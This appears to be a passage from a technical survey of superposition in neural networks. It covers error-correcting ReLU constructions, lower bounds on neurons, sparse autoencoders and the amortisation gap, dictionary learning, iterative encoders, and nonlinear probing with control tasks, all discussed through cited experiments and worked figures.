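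### Removing interference by rounding

Small errors in one layer's ANDs carry into the next layer's inputs and could grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by adding a correction layer after each AND layer.

1. Give each feature a new code, consisting of about √(d/k) randomly chosen neurons with a random sign for each.
2. Let each neuron add up the matched-filter readings of the features in its group, using these signs. Without interference, the sum is 0 if none of the group's features is active, and 1 or −1 if exactly one is.
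3. Round the sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.
4. Pass on the rounded values, which are a fresh copy of the features in the new code.

ReLUs can do the rounding. The function 3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔) is 0 for x below ⅓ and 1 for x above ⅔, and four such steps form the staircase. As long as the interference in each sum stays below ⅓, the layer removes it completely, so reading the new code involves only the fresh interference from its own overlaps, about √(k/d). A network that alternates AND layers with correction layers can carry out a logical circuit with thousands of steps on m features, and it is correct on all but a negligible share of inputs. The width required is about k²m^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

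This correction relies on the features having only two possible values, because rounding would erase the value of a feature active at half strength. Hänni and colleagues list the restriction to binary features and the assumption that features are sparse as limitations.

The construction also needs very large networks before it saves anything. Each neuron adds up about m/√(dk) readings, and each reading has interference of about √(k/d), so the total interference on a neuron is about

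√m · k^(1/4) / d^(3/4).

In the running example this comes to 1.5, far above the limit of ⅓. Lowering it to a fairly safe 0.1 would take about 19,000 neurons, although 4,096 would be enough to give each feature its own neuron. With 40 active features, the design saves dimensions only when there are more than about 400,000 features in total. For 34 million features with 300 active at once, as in the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, it would need about 15 million dimensions.

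The activation vectors of language models are nowhere near that wide. If a model corrects errors among so many features, it must use something that this construction ignores. Perhaps each layer removes interference only from the features it needs, or uses correlations between features. The proof shows that ReLU layers can remove interference in principle, but its construction does not realistically describe a language model.

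### Computing takes more width than storing

These constructions leave open whether a network is limited by the dimension of the vector it reads or by the number of neurons reading it. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of dimension by allowing a separate threshold neuron for every AND. The dictionary and the set of active features are both random. The neuron for features i and j uses the weights aᵢ + aⱼ, so without interference its weighted sum is about 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two features are active.

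A cut-off somewhat above 1.5, the midpoint between one and two active features, balances the risks of false detections and misses better than 1.5 itself, because pairs with one active feature are far more common than pairs with two. The running example has about 162,000 pairs with one active feature and 780 with two, so there are many more opportunities for a false detection than for a miss. When k grows much more slowly than m, Li and colleagues find that all ANDs are correct with high probability once d exceeds 8k ln m for the cut-off of 1.5, or 2k ln m for the best cut-off.

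They also calculate what it takes for the expected number of errors to approach zero. Both figures double, to 16k ln m and 4k ln m, because errors come in clusters. An inactive feature with a very high reading can produce a false AND with many of the active features at once. An input where this happens may be rare enough to ignore when counting failed inputs, yet still add a lot to the average number of errors.

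For the running example, the more detailed formulas give about 6,000 dimensions with the best cut-off and 7,400 with the halfway one, if all ANDs must be correct. Finding the active features with a single threshold took about 2,660. Computing ANDs from a stored vector therefore takes two to three times as many dimensions as reading the features, and both numbers grow roughly in proportion to k. The 8.4 million neurons are a much larger requirement than the dimensions.

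In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) calculate how few neurons a network can use when its inputs, hidden layers and outputs are all in superposition. They write m′ for the number of output features.

| Task | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Store m′ features | Order log m′ can be enough |
| Compute m′ features, lower bound | Order √(m′ log m′) |
| Compute m′ features, explicit construction | Order √m′ · log m′ |

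The lower bound comes from counting. A network's weights determine its behaviour, so a network whose weights take up B bits can perform at most 2ᴮ different tasks. Distinguishing between all possible ordered lists of m′ ANDs takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of n-by-n weight matrices, n² must be at least of order m′ log m′.

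By this measure, even rearranging features takes many weights. Suppose a layer must apply an arbitrary permutation to a million feature values. Specifying the permutation takes about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix with about 1,500 neurons on each side. By the earlier formula for random dictionaries, it takes only about 220 dimensions to store a million features so that a single threshold can find two active ones. For a billion features, the permutation needs about 60,000 neurons on each side, and storage needs about 330 dimensions.

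The lower bound holds for nearly every task in the family, but not all. A permutation that shifts every feature by one place has a very short description, so the counting argument doesn't rule out a small network that performs it. The argument also requires that the order of the outputs matter, and Adler and Shavit obtain weaker bounds when it doesn't. The argument applies to any activation function and any network arrangement, even when at most two input features are active. It still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a small fixed share of the inputs.

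Adler and Shavit's construction nearly matches the bound, but only for very sparse inputs. It gives each AND its own code, a small set of neurons that both of its input features write to. A bias of −1 keeps these neurons inactive unless both features are on. Hänni and colleagues instead give each input feature a code that all of its ANDs share. Giving each AND its own code works well when each input feature takes part in few ANDs, and Adler and Shavit report that later work found such codes in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Extending their construction to inputs with k active features multiplies the number of neurons by about k · 2ᵏ · log m, which exceeds 10¹³ at k = 40.

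A network can hold many more features than it can compute with. For the tasks that Adler and Shavit study, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. This limit doesn't apply to a decoder such as AMP, which runs outside the network and can use any amount of computation. The later layers may therefore lack the capacity to use some of the features that AMP recovers from an activation vector.

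### The compressed-computation dispute

Training may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have a small network that had learned such weights. Its 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. If each neuron handled one input and the network ignored the other 50, the average squared error per active feature would be 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, apparently because it shared neurons among features.

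Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network represented its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A bypass carried this representation directly to the output, alongside the neurons. Because the directions overlapped slightly, each output received its own input plus a little of all the others. To reach its target, the network had to cancel these mixtures as well as compute the ReLUs. The task was equivalent to learning

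ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the small overlaps. The term Mx is linear, and 50 neurons can approximate the largest part of it without computing more than 50 ReLUs.

Several experiments support this explanation. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M fell back to the simple solution's error as soon as they continued training without it. The advantage also grew as M's entries got larger, up to about 0.03. Most of the neurons' weights lay in the 50 or so strongest directions of M. A solution they built from M alone also beat the simple one but didn't match the trained network, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

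Removing the bypass is not enough to make the neurons share features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found that without the bypass, the network still learned half the features perfectly and the rest not at all. They then replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. Four errors of ½ have the same total squared error as one error of 1, but a quarter of the total fourth-power error. The new loss is therefore lower when the network is slightly wrong about every feature than when it is completely wrong about some.

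With the fourth-power loss, the network learned all 100 features about equally well. Each feature was active with a probability of 2%, so an input had two active features on average. The simple solution had a fourth-power loss about 28 times higher than the network's. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by the mean, was below 0.05 for all of these exponents and almost 1 for the squared error.

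The learned solution is a shared binary code. Each feature has weights of about 0.34 to five, six or seven of the 50 neurons, and about −0.02 to the rest. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. A positive input switches on its feature's neurons. A negative input keeps them off, so the output stays near zero, as the ReLU function requires. Other active features may share one or two of these neurons, but seldom all of them.

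Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this account by moving the neuron values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. For every pair with codes of equal length, the output then pointed to the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its binary code and three numbers (the strong weight, the weak weight and the output layer's scale). The rebuilt network's loss was 13% higher than the trained network's. With a hand-made code that gave all neurons equal loads and kept overlaps small, the loss was 12% higher, and with unadjusted random codes it was 90% higher.

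This is good evidence that a trained network can compute more functions than it has neurons, but it is not evidence that the network learned an iterative decoder. The output layer is a linear readout, very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the first layer. A pseudoinverse is the standard linear way to undo a matrix. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also classes the decoder as a linear readout. The outputs are systematically too small, like those of the best linear readout of a random dictionary, because shrinking them reduces the interference on inactive features.

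The network's inputs were not in superposition either. Each had its own dimension, and restoring the random directions in 1,000 dimensions did not change the solution. Features outnumbered dimensions only in the 50 neurons. The later layers of a language model would face the harder task of reading compressed features, computing with them and compressing the results again.

### Signs of error correction in language models

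If a language model removes interference between layers, small changes to its activations should have little effect on later layers. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found regions like this, called activation plateaus, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Within them, the output hardly changed until a perturbation reached a certain size. Hänni and colleagues call this "weak evidence" for error correction. A network might be insensitive to small changes for many reasons, and a correction mechanism should also respond differently to changes along feature directions than to changes along other directions.

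*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tests for that distinction. Suppose a layer responds to each feature's reading only once it reaches a threshold, and a perturbation along one feature's direction is just long enough to reach it. If a perturbation of the same length is split evenly between two perpendicular feature directions, each reading is only 71% as large, so neither reaches the threshold. The mixture would have to be 41% longer to have an effect. If the model instead responded only to the overall size of a perturbation, the mixture would need no extra length.

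They carried out the test in four steps:

1. Take the activation vector of the last token in a short text, usually at layer 2.
2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction without changing its length.
3. Measure how far the activations at the second-to-last layer move, and record the angle at which the movement reaches half of a reference maximum.
4. Repeat this for mixtures of two directions, and fit a curve to the recorded angles.

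The exponent p of the fitted curve summarises the result. It is 2 if the network is equally sensitive to both directions and an even mixture of them needs no extra length, and it increases as mixtures need to be longer. If p were 2, the response would be a quadratic function of the perturbation. Such a function can single out at most d perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space, so it can't favour the many overlapping directions that superposition requires.

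The candidate feature directions were mainly differences between the average activations of matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For these directions, p was about 2.3 across six language models from different developers, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Directions from a sparse autoencoder and from a search for sensitive directions gave smaller values that were still above 2. Random directions and the directions in which the activations vary most gave about 2. In a toy network with known features and built-in error correction, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the test directions rotated away from them.

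The effect is consistent but small. With p = 2.3 and equally sensitive directions, an even mixture must be only about 5% longer than a perturbation along a single direction, compared with 41% for a sharp threshold on each feature. One possible reason, based on the toy network, is that inaccurate candidate directions would lower p even if the correction were strong. The models may instead correct errors only weakly, or meaningful directions may be special for a reason unrelated to interference.

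A direct test of nonlinear reading would need a feature that a linear probe can't read from a layer's activations but that still affects what the model does next. The plateau experiments measure how strongly the model reacts to a perturbation, but they don't check whether a probe could have detected the same change. ReLU networks can be built to remove interference, and small ones learn to share neurons among features. In large models, the evidence so far is that sensitivity differs modestly between meaningful directions and their mixtures. This is compatible with nonlinear reading but doesn't establish that these models read any feature better than a linear probe does.

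## Decoding when the feature directions are unknown

Researchers studying a trained network don't have the dictionary A that decoders such as AMP require. They have to learn the feature directions from recorded activation vectors, which they can collect in whatever number they need. This task is called dictionary learning. Estimating which features are active on one input, given a dictionary, is a separate task called sparse inference. Errors in either task produce bad readings, and a better decoder can't correct wrong directions.

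### Learning the dictionary

The activation vectors alone don't determine the dictionary. For any invertible m-by-m matrix M,

Az = (AM⁻¹)(Mz),

so the dictionary AM⁻¹ with feature values Mz explains the activations just as well as A with z. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because Mz usually has many nonzero entries even when z has few. The matrices that always preserve sparsity only reorder or rescale the features, which does no harm.

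This works only if the features are sparse enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that L1 methods needed about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions in its experiments to recover k active features out of m. By that rule, if a 4,096-dimensional layer stores ten million features, L1 methods can recover the active ones only when no more than about 185 are active at once. Nobody knows whether language models stay below such a limit.

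Classical dictionary learning alternates between two steps. It first holds the feature directions fixed and solves a lasso problem for each activation vector to get the feature values. It then holds those values fixed, refits the directions by least squares, and rescales each direction to length one. Without the rescaling, the method could lower its penalty on feature values by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

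In experiments where the true features are known, researchers can check the learned features with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They correlate each learned feature with each true feature across many inputs, find the best one-to-one matching, and average the absolute correlations of the matched pairs. An MCC of 1 means the method recovered every feature up to order and scale.

### One pass through an encoder

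A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the lasso step with a learned encoder. Leaving out a constant offset, it computes

ẑ = σ(Bᵀy + c) and ŷ = Âẑ,

where B holds one probe vector per feature, c holds the biases, and Â is the learned dictionary. Training adjusts all of these together so that ŷ is close to y and ẑ is sparse. The function σ is a ReLU in the original design. Two popular alternatives are JumpReLU, which sets readings below a learned cut-off to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest readings. In each case the encoder is a set of linear probes followed by a threshold.

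The encoder takes little compute per input because the same trained function infers the codes for all inputs. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE in these terms. The amortisation gap is the amount by which the encoder's output falls short of the best sparse code for the same activation vector. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code every time.

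*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder can't meet this condition when m exceeds d and two or more features can be active together. For the proof, let W = BᵀA be the matrix of the probes' responses to the true feature directions.

1. When feature i is active alone, its reading must equal its value, so Wᵢᵢ = 1.
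2. When features i and j are both active, the reading of feature i is zᵢ + Wᵢⱼzⱼ. This must equal zᵢ, so Wᵢⱼ = 0.
3. The second step applies to every pair, so W must be the identity matrix, which is impossible because its rank is at most d.

The nonlinearity doesn't help because a ReLU can remove a wrong reading of an inactive feature but can't correct the reading of an active one. The same is true of JumpReLU and TopK, which don't change the readings they keep. The theorem requires two active features because one pass can be exact when only one is active, as in the triangle of feature directions.

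The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible sparse input, and it doesn't quantify the gap. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder can recover typical inputs with high probability if its weights start close enough to the true dictionary. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

In the running example with 40 active features, a TopK encoder that uses the true feature directions as probes correctly identifies about 31, while AMP recovers all 40. Both decoders have the correct dictionary, so the TopK encoder's loss comes entirely from inference.

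### Measuring the gap in small experiments

O'Neill and colleagues separated the two tasks in an experiment with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They compared an SAE with three alternatives: an encoder with a hidden layer, sparse coding (which learns a dictionary and runs an optimisation for every input), and an SAE whose encoder was replaced after training with an optimisation.

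Given the true dictionary, the optimisation reached the highest MCC, and the encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. When each method learned its own dictionary, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others. Running the optimisation on the SAE's learned dictionary then helped little. That dictionary was also about 10% worse than sparse coding's, which suggests that errors in the learned directions limited the benefit of better inference.

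The comparison may favour sparse coding. The feature values followed a normal distribution, so half were negative, and a ReLU encoder with one output per feature can't represent both signs.

The results on a language model were different. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 directions in a 768-dimensional space. To score a feature, one copy of GPT-4o wrote an explanation from the texts that activated it most, and another copy used the explanation to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The feature's score was the F1 of those predictions, which combines precision and recall.

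| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average active features | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one pass | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One hidden layer of 8,448 neurons | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Optimisation for each input, 100 steps | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer did best, although it is also amortised. The optimisation should have had the smallest amortisation gap, but it did no better than the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to not having tuned the implementation for a problem of this size.

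The scores also don't measure whether the network uses these features. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues on SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a feature can have a convincing explanation even though its direction is mostly random.

### Withholding combinations of features

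Barin-Pacela and colleagues test whether decoders still work when familiar features appear in new combinations. Their smallest example has three features, each with a value between 0 and 1, in two dimensions. The training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The task is to decide whether feature 1 is above ½.

In the triangle, a linear probe for feature 1 must ignore feature 2 to be right on every mixture of the two, so its vector must be perpendicular to feature 2's direction. Only one such probe exists, up to scale, and it returns z₁ − z₃. With a cut-off at ½, it makes no mistakes on either training pair. On the withheld pair, it detects feature 1 only when z₁ exceeds ½ + z₃. If both values are uniformly distributed, it misses three quarters of the cases it should detect but never raises a false alarm.

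Training on the third pair as well would not solve the problem. The perfect boundary is parallel to the direction of feature 2 for features 1 and 2, but to the direction of feature 3 for features 1 and 3, and one straight line can't be parallel to both. The earlier nonlinear repair for the triangle, which subtracts the smallest reading, handles all three pairs.

In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' larger experiments, between 50 and 10,000 features share fewer dimensions, and the test data again concentrates on combinations missing from the training data. The label is still whether feature 1 is above ½. They compare four kinds of decoder:

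- The oracle has the true dictionary and runs FISTA, a faster version of iterative soft thresholding, on each input.
- Sparse coding also runs FISTA on each input, but learns its dictionary by the classical alternating method.
- The SAEs learn a dictionary and an encoder together.
- The linear probe learns from labelled activations.

To compare them fairly on the label, they train the same simple classifier on each method's estimated feature values.

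The oracle worked at every size, with about 97% accuracy on withheld combinations. The paper reports its MCC as at least 0.95 when discussing results on familiar combinations, and as at least 0.83 in the conclusion, for recovery on withheld ones. The two figures probably describe different test sets, although the paper doesn't say this outright. If so, the oracle loses some precision on new combinations, but hardly enough to affect the label.

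Sparse coding came close to the oracle when it had enough data. With 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. At that point it was 88% accurate on withheld combinations, compared with 68% for the linear probe. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1. All the SAEs were less accurate than the linear probe.

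Sparse coding beat the linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 features, but at 10,000 features its MCC fell to about 0.3 and the linear probe predicted the label better.

The linear probes' own MCC fell even further, to 0.07 at 10,000 features. Most of this fall is unavoidable. By the 2k ln(m/k) rule, the experiment had about 138 dimensions, so the best linear readout could explain only d/m, or 1.4%, of a typical feature's variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.12. The probe was still a good detector, as in the running example, with an AUC of about 0.93 for feature 1 on withheld combinations.

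### Whether the dictionary or the encoder fails

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder computes the wrong feature activations even with a good dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated these causes by keeping each trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. In most cases the MCC hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, though it should have risen sharply if the encoder were the main problem. Sparse coding with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The result was the same when FISTA started from the SAE's estimates instead of from zero.

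This is because the learned directions were far from the true ones. With 5,000 features, the average cosine between them was only 0.2 to 0.35. A TopK SAE marked about ten features as active, the correct number, but only 3% of its selections were right. A ReLU SAE marked about 120, and fewer than 1% were right.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues drew opposite conclusions in two versions of the paper. In the abstract published in a conference proceedings in August 2026, they wrote that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that inference on each input helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the October 2026 version, they identified dictionary learning as the bottleneck and reported that changing the encoder does not close the gap, although they still blamed the encoder in a few passages. The swapped-encoder results support the newer explanation for most of the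 SAEs tested.

TopK SAEs with 100 features are an exception. Their learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on withheld combinations. The TopK encoder itself scored no more than about 0.45 in the experiment that varied the amount of data, and only about half of its selections were correct. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the encoder rather than the dictionary.

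A more flexible encoder doesn't necessarily help with new combinations of features. In the example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the SAE's encoder. The SAE then recovered the pairs it was trained on almost perfectly, but it decoded every withheld pair as one of the combinations from training. FISTA doesn't have this bias because it uses only the dictionary and the current activation vector.

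Dictionary learning may have failed at large sizes partly because it had too little data. The experiments that varied the number of features all used 5,000 training inputs. With ten active features per input, each feature was active about 500 times when there were 100 features, but only about ten times when there were 5,000. In the larger case, the cosines were 0.2 to 0.35. This is about what chance would produce, since the closest of 5,000 random directions to any given direction would have a cosine of roughly a third in that many dimensions, so neither the SAEs nor sparse coding had learned much. Researchers usually train SAEs for language models on far more data, so this result doesn't establish how good those dictionaries are. In the experiments with up to 100,000 inputs, the extra data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs, though these experiments had only 100 features.

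### The same comparison on a language model

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. They learned dictionaries of 16,384 directions for its layer 12 and used the estimated feature values to classify texts. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, with inference on each input | 95.79% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 95.62% |
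| SAE | 94.63% |

Sparse coding beat the SAE by more than a percentage point, but its lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 points. The same benchmark on a smaller model used eight datasets with 1,000 test examples each. If the Gemma test was the same size, the 0.17-point lead amounts to about 14 examples out of 8,000, which could easily be chance.

This test also doesn't withhold any combinations of features. The training and test texts come from the same datasets, so a probe can rely on features that usually occur with the one it is meant to detect. Judging by the synthetic experiments, the linear probe would fall behind when those other features are missing, but the Gemma results don't test this. They do show that a linear probe is hard to beat on ordinary classification tasks.

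### Encoders that iterate

Another response to the amortisation gap is to build the iteration into the SAE and train through it, so that the dictionary adapts to it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) does this with MP-SAE, an encoder that runs a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps.

Iteration affects which features an SAE learns as well as how well it decodes them. Suppose a network stores "dog" and "animal" along separate directions. Both features are active whenever a dog appears, so an SAE can represent the same activations with fewer active features by learning a single direction for "dog plus animal". A sparsity penalty favors this solution, which researchers call feature absorption.

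Costa and colleagues tested for absorption with 20 artificial features: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU SAEs and a variant of TopK absorbed the parents' directions into those of their children. An SAE designed for hierarchies avoided this but distorted the relations among children of the same parent. MP-SAE recovered both these relations and those between parents and children when features at the same level overlapped moderately, but it also failed when they overlapped more. Subtracting the parent first probably helps because the child's direction then has to fit only what is left.

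With the same number of active features, MP-SAE reconstructed the activations of four image models more accurately than the other SAEs did. Its directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the directions it selected together overlapped less. A one-pass encoder has to keep the whole dictionary well separated because it reads all the features at once. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar advantage in small experiments on images of handwritten digits.

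MP-SAE also lets a researcher change the number of active features after training. If r is the remainder and a is the selected direction, with length one, subtracting the match leaves a remainder with squared length

‖r‖² − ⟨a, r⟩².

Another step therefore never increases the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE, by contrast, can have a higher error when it uses more active features than it did in training.

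A lower reconstruction error doesn't mean that the feature values are correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that matching pursuit overestimates the first feature it selects if another active feature overlaps with it. For example, suppose two directions have an inner product of 0.5 and their features have strengths 1 and 0.5. Matching pursuit estimates the first strength as 1.25, subtracts that feature's contribution, and then estimates the second as 0.375. Further steps could correct both values, but an encoder with only one step per active feature stops before it can take them. FISTA adjusts all the values together and avoids this error, though its penalty shrinks them.

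Vompa instead builds an SAE, IHT-SAE, whose encoder uses iterative hard thresholding. The encoder starts from the estimate of a TopK SAE. In each round, it applies a correction whose size is learned, then keeps the k largest estimates. The number of rounds doesn't depend on k, and the encoder can drop a feature it selected by mistake.

Vompa compared the encoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, a language model, and layer 5 of CLIP, an image model. Each SAE had four times as many directions as the layer had dimensions and used up to 32 active features. The table shows R² and how much the model's own loss rose when Vompa replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The figures are averages over three training runs.

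| Encoder | CLIP: R² | CLIP: rise in loss | Qwen3-4B: R² | Qwen3-4B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, every iterative encoder cut the rise in loss by about half or more. On Qwen, four rounds of hard thresholding made no clear difference, and eight or sixteen rounds gave a higher loss than a single pass. MP-SAE cut the rise by more than half, using about as much computation as sixteen rounds of hard thresholding.

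On Qwen, R² is almost the same for all five encoders, although the rise in loss varies by a factor of three. A few extremely strong features probably account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reach an R² of 0.999 by reconstructing those and little else. Training also minimises the reconstruction error, so it does little to improve the reconstruction of weaker features, even if the language model depends on them.

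### How feature sizes affect the choice of decoder

Vompa attributes the difference between the two models to the distribution of feature sizes. In Qwen, the estimated sizes fall off steeply from a few extreme values, while in CLIP they are more even. Matching pursuit is known to work well when each active feature is smaller than the one before it by at least a constant factor.

Suppose the active features have sizes 1, ½, ¼ and so on, with 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions. The interference on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the largest feature is almost 20 times as large. Once the decoder has subtracted it, the largest remaining feature has size ½, but the interference has also halved, so the next feature is just as easy to find. This continues as long as noise and errors in the earlier subtractions stay small.

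Hard thresholding with 32 places has to fill them all in the first round, while the strongest feature is still interfering with the others. The highest reading among the inactive features is typically about 0.18, so only the features of sizes 1, ½ and ¼ reliably exceed it, and most of the other 29 places go to inactive features. Later rounds can remove these, but until then the decoder subtracts contributions from features that aren't active.

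When the sizes are equal, matching pursuit loses this advantage. With 40 active features of size 1, a typical active feature is initially only 3.6 times the standard deviation of the interference, and a wrongly selected feature stays in the estimate. Adjusting all the features together is then more competitive. On CLIP, the difference between MP-SAE and eight rounds of hard thresholding was about as large as the variation between training runs.

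Feature sizes matter here, unlike in noiseless L1 minimisation, because these encoders stop after a few steps and limit the number of active features. Vompa's explanation fits the results from both models, but the models also differ in many other ways. The size estimates also come from the trained SAEs, so they partly depend on the encoder that produced them. A stronger test would use synthetic data where the true features are known and vary only the feature sizes.

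## Nonlinear probes on trained networks

Sparse coding and message passing need the feature directions, which researchers often can't learn accurately, but a nonlinear probe doesn't. Researchers label activation vectors according to one property and train a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, to predict the labels. If the MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails, the activations contain enough information to predict the property. This result doesn't show how the probed network stores that information or whether it uses it.

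### Four explanations for the same result

At least four different situations can let an MLP beat a linear probe, and each needs its own test.

| Explanation | What the activations contain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | The feature has its own direction, but other active features interfere with the linear reading | Check whether the linear probe's errors grow with the number and strength of overlapping active features |
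| Nonlinear encoding | The feature's value appears as an angle, a magnitude or some other pattern | Check whether the same change in the feature always shifts the activations by the same vector |
| A different choice of feature | A related feature has its own direction | Redefine the feature, or train a separate linear probe for each value of a second variable |
| Computation by the probe | Only the ingredients of the answer have directions | Give the same MLP nothing but the ingredients |

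Matched texts help to distinguish features that are stored linearly but crowded by others from features that are stored nonlinearly. The test subtracts the activation vectors of two texts that differ only in one feature. If the network stores features linearly, the difference is the feature's direction times the change in its value, because everything the texts share cancels. A crowded feature therefore produces the same difference in every pair, even though a linear probe misreads it in individual texts. If the difference depends on the feature's starting value or on the rest of the text, the network doesn't store the feature along a fixed direction.

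Four matched texts can show whether a network stores a combination of features or only its ingredients. Suppose an MLP detects French questions. Let y₁₁ be the activation vector for a French question, y₁₀ for a French statement, y₀₁ for an English question and y₀₀ for an English statement. If the network stores only "French" and "question", each along its own direction, then

y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀ = 0,

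because each direction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the network also stores "French question" as a feature of its own, the sum equals that feature's direction. An MLP can detect French questions in both cases, so its accuracy alone can't separate them. Real texts rarely differ in exactly one property, so researchers would have to average over many sets of four.

### Usable information

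Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what a reader is able to compute. Their definition starts with a predictive family 𝒱, which is a set of permitted predictors. Each predictor f receives X, here the activation vector, and returns a probability for every possible value of Y, here the feature. The remaining uncertainty about Y is

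H_𝒱(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Y) that any predictor f in 𝒱 can reach.

H_𝒱(Y | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictors receive no activation vector. The usable information is the difference:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, the usable information is Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear regressions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is R² times the variance of Y. 𝒱 must allow predictors to ignore X, so the usable information is never negative.

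Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about its subject, in Shannon's sense, as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decrypting the message creates usable information, whereas no processing can increase Shannon's mutual information. A later layer of a network can therefore make a feature linearly readable even though an earlier layer already determined its value.

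The choice of family matters even among linear probes. In the code y = z₁ − z₂, which stores two features in one number, the best linear regression explains half the variance of z₁. Logistic regression also uses a single weighted sum, but passes it through a sigmoid to get a probability. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, logistic regression can remove about 98% of the uncertainty about z₁, as much as any decoder can. An MLP would look far better than linear regression but no better than logistic regression, although researchers call both regressions linear probes.

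With unlimited data, a large enough MLP does at least as well as a linear probe, because it can imitate one. With limited data it can do worse, because richer families of probes need more examples to avoid overfitting. The guarantees that Xu and colleagues prove for estimates of usable information are also weaker for these families. When an MLP does extract more information, the definition of usable information counts all of it, regardless of how much computation the MLP itself performed.

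### Control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using control tasks that a probe can only solve by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. The activations can't contain these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

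| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

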